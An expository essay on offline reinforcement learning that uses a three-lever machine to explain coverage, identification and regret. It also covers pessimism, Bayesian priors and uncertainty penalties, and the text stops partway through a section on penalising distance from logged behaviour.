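# What logged data cannot tell us about actions nobody took

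## Logged data and the outcomes it leaves open

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Usually the learner acts, sees what follows and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot act and has to work out a good way of behaving from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point to medicine as a field where this may be the only option. Hospitals hold the treatment histories of real patients, and no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on new ones.

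A record of decisions contains only the results of the decisions people made. If doctors never gave a certain drug to a certain kind of patient, we can't tell from their records whether the drug would cure such patients or kill them. How safe it is to act on a record therefore depends on its coverage, meaning which situations and actions it includes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point alongside its basic description of offline learning.

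### A machine with three levers

Take a small machine with a lamp on the front and three levers, A, B and C. In each round a player looks at the lamp, pulls one lever, and gets either a coin or nothing. The colour of the lamp is the *state*, the situation in which the player has to choose. The pull is the *action* and the coin is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions given the state, and it may involve chance: "when the lamp is green, pull A 99 times in 100 and B otherwise" is a policy. The *environment* is the rule, unknown to the player, that fixes what follows each action in each state. Here that means how often each lever pays under each colour of lamp, and what colour the lamp shows next. (The usual formal version is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state after each action.)

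Suppose somebody has played this machine for 1,000 rounds and recorded each one. The lamp was green throughout. The player pulled A 990 times and got 594 coins, pulled B ten times and got five coins, and never pulled C. This record of states, actions and outcomes is the *log*, and *offline* learning means learning from the log without being able to pull any more levers. The rule that chose the levers, here the 99-in-100 rule, is the *behaviour policy*. Whoever studies the log usually wants to predict or improve on the results of a different rule, the *target policy*.

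The *support* of the behaviour policy is the set of state-action pairs that it has a positive chance of producing. In the course notes *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu writes the support for a single state s as {a : π_β(a | s) > 0}, where π_β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy picks action a in state s. The support under the green lamp is {A, B}.

Support is a property of the rule, and the log is only a sample of what the rule does, so an action can have support and still be missing from the log. If the player pulled C once in a thousand rounds on average, a log of 1,000 rounds would contain no pull of C about 37% of the time. Someone who sees only that log can't distinguish this player from one who never pulls C. The difference matters because a longer log would eventually include pulls of C only if the player sometimes pulls it.

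### Often, rarely and never

Lever A paid on 60% of its 990 pulls, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Lever B paid on half of its ten pulls, with a margin of roughly 31 points, so B could easily be better than A or much worse. B's margin is wide only because it has so few pulls. If the same player continues to 100,000 rounds, B will have about 1,000 pulls and a margin of about 3 points, but C will still have no pulls, even after ten million rounds.

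The difference between rare and absent actions also matters when scoring a target policy. One common method multiplies each recorded reward by the target policy's probability of taking that action, divided by the behaviour policy's. If the target policy splits its pulls evenly between A and B, each pull of B gets a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50. With only ten pulls of B, the estimate is imprecise, but it can still be computed. If the target policy splits its pulls evenly between A and C, the weight on C would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and the log contains no pulls of C to weight.

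*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) handles this by splitting the target policy's value into two parts. One part comes from actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes, and the log is enough to estimate it. The other comes from actions the behaviour policy has zero probability of taking. On the machine, the A-and-C policy earns 0.30 coins a round from its pulls of A, plus half of whatever C pays on average, and the log contains no information about that second term. A statistician can always fit a model to the pulls of A and B and use it to predict C's average payout. As Khan and colleagues point out, this works only if the model extrapolates correctly, a strong assumption that nobody can check against the log.

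Economists call this the difference between *estimation*, which concerns how close a finite sample brings us to a quantity, and *identification*, which concerns whether an infinite sample would determine it. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes the distinction as one between "how" we learn from data and "what" we can learn from it. The term "identification" comes from Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed in 1949 that one should reason from a "hypothetical knowledge of the probability distribution of the observations". A quantity is *unidentified* if it would remain undetermined even with that knowledge, which eliminates sampling error. B's payout is identified but poorly estimated, while C's is unidentified.

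Manski (2022) notes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but more data of the same kind does not solve an identification problem. Only stronger assumptions or a new sampling method that yields a different kind of data can help.

C is a lever on the same machine as A and B, so it presumably pays about half the time. That assumption seems mild and may well be right, but it comes from the analyst, not the log. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, complains that researchers make such assumptions far too readily because journals and the public reward definite answers. He is also unconvinced by the appeal to Occam's razor, which favors the simplest environment that fits the data. Plenty of philosophers and AI researchers disagree, and some hold that simpler hypotheses are more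 likely to be true. Even if they're right, nobody has observed C, so any probability that it is harmless is only as trustworthy as the preference for simplicity behind it. An educated guess is fine when the worst outcome is a lost coin, but when a patient could die, the quality of the assumption is most of what matters.

The literature on offline learning mostly assumes that the data include the important actions. Levine and colleagues assume adequate coverage explicitly, because if the data contain no examples of high-reward behaviour, it may be impossible to discover any, and an offline algorithm can do nothing about that. Theorists have tried to define adequate coverage. In *A Tutorial*, Che (2025) tabulates combinations of conditions under which offline learning needs only a reasonable amount of data. Every successful combination requires the data to cover the behaviour of at least one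 policy, and some require coverage of all policies. Coverage is again measured by a ratio, between how often a policy would produce a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. The larger the ratio, the more data is needed. When the ratio is infinite, consistent improvement of the policy is impossible without further assumptions, according to Steier (2025) in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*.

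### States nobody has visited

So far the lamp has been green. Lever C under a green lamp is an untried action in a familiar state, and the player can avoid it by pulling A or B, whose effects there are known. Now suppose the lamp turns red, which it never did in the log. The player has no record of what any lever does under a red lamp, and so has no tested action to choose. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes untried actions from unfamiliar states, and describes coping with unfamiliar states as the main bottleneck for the offline methods of its time.

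An untried action can lead to an unvisited state (perhaps C turns the lamp red), but so can small errors. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a new policy may visit states for which the dataset holds no information, and Levine and colleagues give bounds on how many mistakes can result. Suppose a policy is trained to copy perfect expert actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over a task of H steps, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. One mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where the error rate ε no longer applies, and it may go on making mistakes until the task ends. If the learner can instead collect the states its own policy reaches and get the expert's action for each, the guarantee improves to Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds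 are about 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively, ignoring a constant factor. These are worst-case bounds, and the policy may make far fewer mistakes on a given task.

The example of a machine with one lamp makes the problem look simpler than it is. Cohen and Hutter (2020) observe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that exactly the same state hardly ever occurs twice in a complex environment. No two patients, for example, have identical charts. Strictly speaking, nearly every state is new, so any use of a log relies on a judgement about which states are similar enough for the results to carry over.

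### Trial and error, and where it stops working

Online learners, which act and learn at the same time, can find out about lever C by pulling it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes how standard algorithms for bandit problems, which closely resemble the three-lever machine, begin by pulling every arm at least once. An online learner that overestimates C will pull it, get nothing, and lower its estimate. Liu stresses that an offline learner with the same mistaken estimate gets no such correction.

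The standard measure of what a learner loses by trying things is *regret*, which is how far its results fall short of a stated comparison, such as the best policy or a mentor. A mentor is a human or known-safe policy that can choose an action when the learner asks. If C never pays, ten trial pulls leave the learner about six coins behind a player who always pulls A.

Losing six coins matters little over a thousand rounds, and even less over a million. The usual theoretical goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. Exploration is compatible with that goal as long as the loss from each mistake is limited.

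Now suppose C jams the machine permanently. A player who tries C in the first round loses about 600 coins in a game of 1,000 rounds and about 6,000 in a game of 10,000. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the game, and nothing the player does afterwards can reduce it.

A *catastrophe* is harm that cannot be undone, so later learning does not make up for it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word for serious medical errors and robotic vehicle crashes as well as for society-wide disasters.

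When an action could be catastrophic, trying it to learn its outcome may be the thing to avoid. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can only guess which is which. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar, earlier example due to Marcus Hutter, in which there are two possible environments and any policy's regret grows in proportion to time in one of them.

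Many online algorithms come with guarantees, mostly because their setup excludes the problem of irreversible mistakes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) observes that much of the field considers only environments in which every state can be reached from every other, so there is always a way back. Other work resets the learner to a starting point at regular intervals. A less visible approach scores the learner only on how well it does from its current position. Plaut and colleagues remark that, on this measure, an agent that has landed in Hell counts as a success, because all of its remaining actions are equally good. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that algorithms designed to achieve low regret across sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore randomly.

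All of this is reasonable in the setting it was made for, where a program learning a board game can always start another game. But a guarantee that assumes a reset does not apply to a car that has hit a pedestrian, because the collision can't be undone.

In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, the learner sees an input in each round and either commits to a risky action or abstains for a reward of zero. They prove that committing in the first round, whatever the input, can make expected regret infinite. The proof needs rather extreme inputs, whose average distance from familiar inputs is infinite, so it is better read as a warning about indiscriminate exploration than as a forecast. But abstaining gives no information about what committing would have brought. A player who is too careful ever to pull C ends up with a log that has no outcomes for C, the same gap they would face if they had been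 given the log of someone else who never pulled it.

The cautious attitude also has a precise form, *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across the environments still considered possible. On the machine, this means staying with A as long as a jam is still considered possible and A's record stays good.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) treats pessimism as the counterpart of optimism, the principle of choosing the policy with the best best-case outcome, which online learners use to decide what to explore. An optimistic learner favours the untried action C because it might turn out very well, and assumes that later gains can offset an early mistake. Pessimism doesn't need that assumption, but it gives the learner no reason ever to find out about C, so Cohen and Hutter pair their pessimistic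 agent with a mentor who can try what the agent won't.

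## Two environments that produce the same log

A short proof shows that no analysis of the log can determine what lever C does. This includes methods not yet invented, because the proof concerns the log itself, not how it is analyzed.

Suppose two machines look alike, and on both, lever A pays 60% of the time and lever B pays half the time. Lever C always pays on one machine, the good world, and never pays on the other, the bad world. If a player plays a long game on each machine without ever pulling C, nobody can tell which log came from which machine, because the machines differ only in C.

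### The proof

More generally, suppose two environments have the same starting state, and each state-action pair in the support of the behaviour policy has the same chance of leading to any given reward and next state in both. Then every possible log has the same probability in both environments.

To see why, write out the probability of a log. Levine and colleagues express the probability of a run of states and actions as a product, and adding the rewards gives

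π_β(a₁ | s₁) × P(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π_β(a₂ | s₂) × P(r₂, s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

As before, π_β is the behaviour policy, and P(r, s′ | s, a) is the probability of reward r and next state s′ after action a in state s.

Every state-action pair in a log that can occur in the first environment belongs to the support, because the player had a positive chance of producing it. The P terms for that log are therefore the same in both environments. The π_β terms are also the same, because they describe the player and don't depend on the environment. So the log has the same probability in both environments. The probabilities of all the logs that can occur in the first environment add up to one, so they also add up to one in the second, and any other log has probability zero there. This proof holds for logs of any length.

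An algorithm here is any rule that turns a log, possibly along with random numbers, into an answer. If the logs have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the answers. An algorithm that recommends C 30% of the time in the good world also recommends it 30% of the time in the bad world. A bigger computer or a cleverer method changes that percentage by the same amount in both worlds.

Statisticians call this kind of reasoning a two-point lower bound. If two environments call for different answers and the data can't distinguish them, or could only with many more samples, every method goes wrong in at least one of them. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, use a simple case to explain why coverage matters. One state pays +1 in the first environment and −1 in the second, and everything else pays nothing, so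 a learner can tell the two apart only if the data includes a visit to that state. If the relevant state-action pair makes up one sample in a thousand, the learner needs about a thousand samples to see it once. If the pair's share is zero, no number of samples is enough.

The proof applies only to questions that lead outside the support. Levine and colleagues say that offline learning is at its core about answering counterfactual queries, or "what if" questions, because a policy can only improve on the recorded behaviour by doing something different. We can answer many of these questions well, including "What if the player had pulled B every time?", if the log is long enough.

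### A small mistake that costs a hundred times more

Those questions can matter even to a learner that only takes actions within the support. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a game in which the player first chooses between two actions, u and v. One pays a coin half the time and the other slightly more often, say 51% of the time. The better-paying action leads through an intermediate state to a final state, s_B, and the other leads to s_A.

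Each final state has three actions, x, y and z. The logged player always chooses z there, which gives a reward of 1 in s_B and 0 in s_A. In s_A, one of x and y would give a reward of 1 and the other −2, but the log contains neither action. Versions of the game with x and y swapped therefore produce identical data, as the good and bad worlds do. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the versions are equally likely, no algorithm, randomised or not, can do better on average than one that picks z in both final states.

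Someone who knew which of x and y was safe would lose only 0.01 coins on average by choosing wrongly between u and v, because they would collect 1 coin at the end either way. Someone with only the log has to settle for z. If they choose wrongly at the start, they end up in s_A, collect nothing there, and earn 0.5 coins on average instead of 1.51. Not having data about x and y makes the loss from the same mistake about a hundred times larger.

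The mistake is also easy to make, because distinguishing a 50% payout from a 51% payout takes on the order of 10,000 observations, and the intermediate stage can have so many states that tracing where u and v lead is no quicker. The log covers the best policy completely, since it contains both u and v and plenty of z. The gap in the data can still harm the learner's performance, because a single mistake leads to a place where the only good action is one that nobody has tried.

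When the log doesn't cover the best policy, the learner's loss may never go away. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a bound on this loss with one part that shrinks as the log grows and another that stays constant. The constant part is the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy that the data support. In the good world, that gap is 0.4 coins a round, the difference between C and A, and more pulls of A and B would not reduce it.

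### Choosing a lever anyway

Suppose the log is so long that A's average payout of 0.6 is known exactly, and an analyst has to estimate C's average payout. The true value is 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad world. For any estimate, the errors in the two worlds add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Choosing the estimate partly at random doesn't help, because the average errors still add up to at least 1. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is wrong by half a coin in either world.

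The player can still make a decision without an estimate. Let p be the probability of pulling C, with A as the alternative. In the good world, the player earns 0.6 + 0.4p on average and could have earned 1, so the regret is 0.4(1 − p). In the bad world, the player earns 0.6(1 − p) on average and could have earned 0.6, so the regret is 0.6p. Raising p lowers the regret in the good world and raises it in the bad world. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.4, where both are 0.24.

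| Chance of pulling C | Average coins, good world | Average coins, bad world | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

A pessimist chooses the top row, because never pulling C guarantees 0.6 whatever reward C gives. Someone minimising worst-case regret chooses the middle row, which guarantees only 0.36 but never falls more than 0.24 short of the best possible result.

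Both criteria have serious defenders. Manski, who has argued for minimising worst-case regret in medicine, complains that conventional statistical tests give too little weight to how much patients lose when a decision is wrong. The mixed answer also appears in problems other than the levers. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) restates a 2007 result of Manski's about choosing between two treatments when some outcomes are missing. Unless one treatment is better under every possible value of the missing data, the regret-minimising rule gives each treatment to some share of the patients, even when their records are identical.

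Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a general class of problems, a decision-maker who wants the best guaranteed welfare can do no better than to ignore all the data. They also prove that when the identification problem is severe enough, every rule that minimises worst-case regret sometimes leaves the decision to chance. On the machine, a pessimist does use the log, to prefer A to B, but will not pull C, whatever the log contains, as long as C might pay less than A.

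Pessimism is easily confused with a rule that assumes the worst possible world and takes the best action there. Liu and colleagues compare the two. Suppose action x gives a reward of 1 and y gives 0 in one world, while x gives 0.49 and y gives 0.51 in another. The second world is worse because the highest reward available there is 0.51. A player who assumes that world chooses y, which gives 0.02 more than x there but 1 less in the first world. A pessimistic player compares the worst result of each action and chooses x, which guarantees at least 0.49.

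### The analyst supplies the range

So far C's payout has been between 0 and 1. Now suppose a pull of C can cost 1,000 coins. In the bad world, each pull of C leaves the player 1,000.6 coins worse off than a pull of A, so the regret there is 1,000.6p. Setting this equal to the regret in the good world, 0.4(1 − p), gives a p of about 0.0004, or one pull in 2,500. The log is the same as before, and only the worst result the analyst is willing to consider has changed.

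In general, if C's average payout could be anything from L to U, with A's 0.6 somewhere in between, the probability of pulling C that minimises regret is (U − 0.6)/(U − L). This depends on the best case as much as the worst. If C's average payout could be anything from 0 to 1,000, the formula gives 0.9994, so a player minimising regret pulls the untried lever almost every time. If the range is −1,000 to 1,000, the probability is about 0.5. Minimising regret is therefore cautious only if the analyst's assumptions about C are already pessimistic.

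The log can't supply L and U, as a formula from Manski shows. Suppose an analyst wants to know the average outcome if a whole population received some treatment, and assumes nothing about how the people who didn't receive it would have done. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the data narrow that average to an interval whose width is the share of people who didn't receive the treatment. For a treatment nobody received, that share is 100%, so the interval is the entire range the analyst began with. If outcomes have no lower or upper limit, the data don't bound the average at all.

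In this sense, no algorithm can use the log to bound what an untried action will do. Suppose software reads the log and certifies that a pull of C costs at most 50 coins. In another possible environment, a pull costs 51 coins and logs like this one are just as common, so the software issues the same certificate equally often and is wrong each time. The same is true for any other finite limit. A valid certificate would need a limit on C's cost from outside the log, such as a fuse that caps how much the machine can take.

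By contrast, a policy that stays with A and never pulls C keeps its guarantee of 0.6 for every value of L, because its payoff doesn't depend on what C does. The player may forgo as much as 0.4 coins a round, which is reasonable to avoid a possible loss of 1,000 but not if the worst outcome is losing one coin.

### A hundred steps at one per cent

Real policies usually make many decisions in a row, most of them familiar. Suppose a new policy has an independent 1% chance of leaving the support on each step. The chance that it stays inside for 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so it has a 63% chance of leaving at least once. Over 500 steps, that chance is more than 99%. To keep it down to 1% over 100 steps, the chance of leaving on each step has to be about one in ten thousand.

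Until the policy takes its first unsupported action, its results have the same distribution in any two environments that agree on the support. So the gap between its average results in the two environments is at most the chance that it ever takes an unsupported action, multiplied by the largest difference that could follow. If that difference is 1,000 coins, a policy with a 1% chance of taking an unsupported action during the task has a gap of at most 10 coins. If the chance is 63%, the gap could be more than 600 coins.

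An analyst who knows the behaviour policy's support, meaning the actions it could take in each state, can use the log to estimate how often a new policy will take an action outside that support. The estimate depends only on the steps before the first such action, which the log covers. The analyst can't use the log to determine what would happen after that action.

In the worst case behind the H²ε bound on copying mistakes, a policy that leaves familiar territory never gets back. If the chance of leaving is 1% at each step, an average of about half a step in a ten-step task falls at or beyond the point of departure, compared with about 37 steps in a hundred-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore increases the average number of such steps about seventyfold.

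The one-in-2,500 answer from the thousand-coin case also works less well when the choice is repeated. A player who pulls C with that probability in each round has a 98% chance of pulling it at least once in 10,000 rounds. If the loss of 1,000 coins stands for a death or a ruined machine, such a small probability only delays it.

### Prior odds that never move

A Bayesian might answer that we don't have to treat the good and bad worlds as equally plausible, because most levers on most machines are harmless. The Bayesian would give each world a sensible prior probability, update it on the log, and choose the lever with the higher expected payout.

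This does produce a decision. With a reward of 1 or 0 from C, pulling it is worthwhile if the probability of the good world is above 60%. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two worlds by the ratio of the log's probabilities in those worlds. These probabilities are equal, as proved earlier, so the ratio is 1. Someone who starts at three to one in favour of the good world is still at three to one after ten million rounds.

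Bayesians often reassure critics that enough evidence will bring people with different priors together. That doesn't happen here. If one analyst puts the good world at 70% and another at 50%, they will disagree about whether to pull C for as long as the player leaves it alone. With a possible loss of 1,000 coins, the good world has to be about 99.96% likely before C is worth pulling, and no log of this kind can bring anybody up to that figure. (Cohen and Hutter turn the constancy of such odds to good use in a safety theorem about an agent with a mentor.)

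The log can still change the overall probability that C is good, even though it contains no direct evidence about C. Suppose some factories build generous machines and others build stingy ones. An analyst gives a 40% chance to "A pays 0.6 and C is good", 10% to "A pays 0.6 and C is bad", 10% to "A pays 0.2 and C is good", and 40% to "A pays 0.2 and C is bad", so C starts with a 50% chance of being good. A long log shows that A pays 0.6, which rules out the two cases where A pays 0.2 and raises the probability that C is good to 80%.

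That is real learning, and much of what people know about untried things comes from reasoning like this. But the log only showed that A pays 0.6. The four-to-one odds that C is good on such a machine were already in the prior. Those odds may deserve a lot of trust if they came from experience with hundreds of similar machines, but if the analyst made them up, the 80% is unfounded too.

### Generalising from A and B

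Machine learning models often do very well on cases they have not seen, so the claim that nothing can be learned about C may seem strange.

A model generalises by excluding environments. Suppose the levers stand in a row, in the order A, B, C, and the analyst fits a straight line through the payouts. A pays 0.6 and B pays 0.5, so the line predicts 0.4 for C. This excludes both the good world and the bad world, because neither lies on the line. A curve through the same two points fits the log just as well and can give any payout for C. A weaker rule, such as that neighbouring levers can't differ by more than 0.1, would leave a range from 0.4 to 0.6 for C. Smoothness assumptions like this are common in medical work.

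The usual way to check a model is to hold back part of the data and see how well the model predicts it. This doesn't help with C, because the held-back part contains no pulls of C either. The model is equally likely to pass the test in both worlds. A log can sometimes show that an assumption fails where there are data, but it can't confirm that the assumption holds where there are none.

Manski gives an example in which records from three doctors, with minimal assumptions, put the survival rate under a treatment between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first doctor's patients, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second's, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If we assume that the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The records would have refuted this assumption if the three ranges had no value in common. But the overlap doesn't prove it, because rates of 0.65, 0.3 and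 0.9 would fit the same records.

Even when an assumption about a task is correct, the data may not be enough to learn from. Che describes a theorem about tasks in which the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the data include variation in all of those features. In supervised learning, these conditions would make it possible to learn from a reasonable amount of data. In offline learning, the number of samples needed can grow like (d/2) to the power of H, where H is the number of steps. With ten features, that is nearly ten million samples for ten steps and about 95 trillion for twenty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) reports that in tasks that never end, the best policy can be impossible to learn even from infinitely many samples, with the same kind of coverage and only two states.

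Some guesses about C can still be better than others. Manski discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about objects that have always looked green and might turn blue tomorrow. Past observations fit both possibilities, yet Manski thinks that a scientist who understands the physics of colour can reasonably believe one prediction and not the other. That seems right, but the scientist's confidence comes from knowing how colour works. An analyst who predicts C's payout needs comparable knowledge of how the machine works, which fitting a curve to A and B doesn't provide. An engineer who has taken the machine apart may have that knowledge, and could then exclude the bad world for good reasons.

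Climate science shows that deciding what to exclude can be hard even when researchers share a great deal of knowledge. Manski points out that several dozen groups run models that have the same basic physics but represent the details differently. Comparing the models with the historical record hasn't produced an agreed ranking, and nobody has shown that a model that fits the past well will also predict the future well. Manski and two colleagues therefore propose keeping several credible models and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across them.

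### When somebody has written down what C does

Suppose the machine comes with a manual with a warning that pulling lever C jams the mechanism. A program that can read the manual now has information about a lever nobody in the log has pulled. People get much of their knowledge this way too. For example, nearly everyone knows that drinking bleach is harmful, though few have done it.

This is not a counterexample to the proof, because the two worlds no longer produce the same record. The manual is part of the data, and if its author knew the machine, the manual for the good world wouldn't contain the warning. The player's behaviour can also differ between the worlds. A player who avoids C after watching it ruin somebody else's machine would have pulled it in the good world, so the absence of C from the log is evidence of danger. The proof assumes that the player chooses levers by the same rule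 in both worlds, which could easily be false for an experienced doctor who never prescribes a certain drug.

How much a description helps depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the manual describes C as safe, and such descriptions are correct nine times out of ten in either world. An analyst who started at even odds moves to nine to one in favour of the good world. Those odds are enough to justify pulling C if the worst outcome is that it pays nothing. With 1,000 coins at risk, the analyst would need odds of about 2,500 to one, far higher than the manual can provide.

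The nine-in-ten figure also needs a justification. An analyst can check the manual's claims about A and B against the log, and may find them all accurate. That supports the claim about C only if the author was as careful about C, the lever nobody pulls, as about A and B. If the author never tried C and guessed, the manual would be the same in both worlds, so reading it would not change the odds.

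## Choosing among a thousand actions when only one is well tested

With three levers, an analyst can easily see that nobody pulled C. When there are a thousand options, a program usually compares them, and the simplest program picks the one with the highest average in the log. Buckman and colleagues give an example in which this program performs about as badly as possible.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 levers. The first pays a coin 99% of the time, and each of the other 999 pays a coin 1% of the time. The log contains 10,000 pulls of the first lever and one pull of each of the others. A program that picks the lever with the highest average payout in the log will almost never pick the first, even though it is the best choice.

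A lever pulled once has an average of either 0 or 1. The first lever's average is 1 only if all 10,000 pulls paid, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. So any bad lever that paid on its only pull has a higher average than the first lever. The program avoids picking a bad lever only if all 999 of them failed to pay. Each had a 99% chance of failing, so the probability of this is 0.99 to the power of 999, or about 4 in 100,000. A typical log contains about ten bad levers with an average of 1, and the program chooses one of them and then earns 0.01 coins a pull instead of 0.99.

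A little more data would fix this. With two pulls of each bad lever, the chance that any of the 999 has a perfect record falls to about 9.5%, because a perfect record now requires two lucky results. With three pulls each, the chance is about 0.1%. All the levers have support here, so this is a problem of estimation.

Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse. Some scores are too high by chance and some too low, and a program that looks for the highest score tends to find one that is too high. A program that plans over many steps chooses among whole policies, and there are far more of those than the thousand levers in the example. On a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves from each, there are 4⁶⁴ ways to assign one move to every square, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Buckman and colleagues admit that the example, with its lopsided log, may seem contrived, but they argue that most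 policies in a realistic task are bad and poorly tested, so a policy with an inflated score is probably bad. Their argument fits the overestimation that researchers often see in practice, though it isn't a theorem.

### Removing the 999 pulls

If we now delete the single pulls, the log contains only the first lever. The averages for the other levers are then zero divided by zero, and the program must use some number in their place.

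If the programmer fills in 0 for every untried lever, the program always picks the first lever. If the programmer fills in 1, it always picks an untried one. If the programmer fills in a random number between 0 and 1 for each, every number has a 1% chance of exceeding 0.99. The chance that none does is again about 4 in 100,000, so the program nearly always picks an untried lever. The log is the same in all three cases, so the program's choice depends on the filled-in numbers.

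Buckman and colleagues filled in the missing values at random in one of their experiments. Their theorems hold for any values within the permitted range, since the data give no reason to prefer one. A neural network also fills in missing values, but this is harder to notice because it outputs a number for every action, including actions that never occur in its training data.

Filling in 0 works well on this machine only because the untried levers happen to be bad.

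### Why one overestimate is enough

Buckman and colleagues prove a general bound on what a decision-maker loses by trusting scores. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its score. Let x\* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest score. Then

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The left side is the regret. In the minimum, f(x\*) − f(x) is how much worse x is than the best option, and f(x) − f̂(x) is how far x's score falls below its true value. The minimum is small if at least one good option has a score that isn't far below its true value. The maximum is the largest overestimate, so it is small only if no option's score is badly inflated.

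The proof takes a few lines. For any option x, the regret equals

[f(x\*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

because the added terms cancel. The middle bracket is never positive, since x̂ has the highest score, so dropping it can only raise the total. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option, which can't exceed the largest overestimate. The rest holds for every x, so it holds for the x that makes it smallest.

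On the thousand-lever machine, a lucky lever has a score of 1 and a true value of 0.01, so the largest overestimate is 0.99. The minimum is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Adding the two gives a bound of 0.98, which is exactly what the program loses.

Underestimates do much less damage than overestimates. The program could score all 999 bad levers at minus a million and still choose correctly. It could even score the first lever at 0.5, as long as every other score was lower. If a second lever paid 98% of the time, a very low score for the first would cost at most 0.01 coins a pull, provided the second lever's score was accurate. Underestimates cause a large loss only when they affect every good option.

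### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

One remedy is to lower each score by an amount that depends on how little data there is behind it. For a single choice among k actions that pay between 0 and 1, Buckman and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty of action a becomes

u(a) = min{ √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n(a)) ), 1 }

Here n(a) is the number of times the action appears in the log, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the k error margins is too small. The error margin u(a) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to be from the true value. The program computes each action's average, subtracts α × u(a), and picks the action with the highest result. α ranges from 0 (no pessimism) to 1.

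With 1,000 levers, δ at 5% and α at 1, the first lever's penalty is about 0.023, so its score is about 0.967. A lever with one pull gets the maximum penalty of 1, so even a perfect record gives it a score of 0, and the program picks the first lever. If we delete the single pulls again, the untried levers also get the maximum penalty, so their scores can't exceed 0 whatever value between 0 and 1 we fill in. An untried lever that always pays would need about 4,900 pulls before its score exceeded the first lever's.

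For a task with many steps, the program applies the penalty at each one. The value of a state s under a policy π becomes

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − α u(s, a) ]

where r̂ and P̂ are the average rewards and transition frequencies in the log. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a coin on the next step is worth 0.99 of a coin now. The uncertainty u(s, a) is larger than before by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because an error about one step can affect everything that follows. A policy that often enters poorly recorded territory collects many penalties. (Cohen and Hutter's agent applies pessimism to whole models of the world.)

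With this penalty, the regret bound becomes

regret ≤ min over x of { f(x\*) − f(x) + (1 + α) u(x) } + (1 − α) × max over x of u(x)

When α is 0, the maximum is 1 on the thousand-lever machine, and the bound is useless because no regret can exceed 1. When α is 1, the maximum drops out but the uncertainty of the good option counts twice, so the first lever gives a bound of 2 × 0.023, or about 0.046. Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1.

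The two parts of the bound correspond to two kinds of coverage that Che describes. Keeping the maximum small requires data on every policy, which is hopeless in a game like Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy. To keep the minimum small, we need data on only one good policy, which recordings of a skilled player can provide.

The penalty has to differ between options to have any effect. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves a lucky lever at −4 and the first lever at −4.01, so the program still picks the lucky one. In the regret bound, the largest overestimate falls by 5 and the minimum rises by 5, so the bound stays the same. The penalties are also equal if the log contains one pull of every lever, including the first, and the program then just compares averages.

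### Penalising distance from the log

A program can also subtract a penalty for departing from the logged behaviour, without measuring how uncertain each action is. The penalty in each state is

α × TV(π, π̂) / (1 − γ)²

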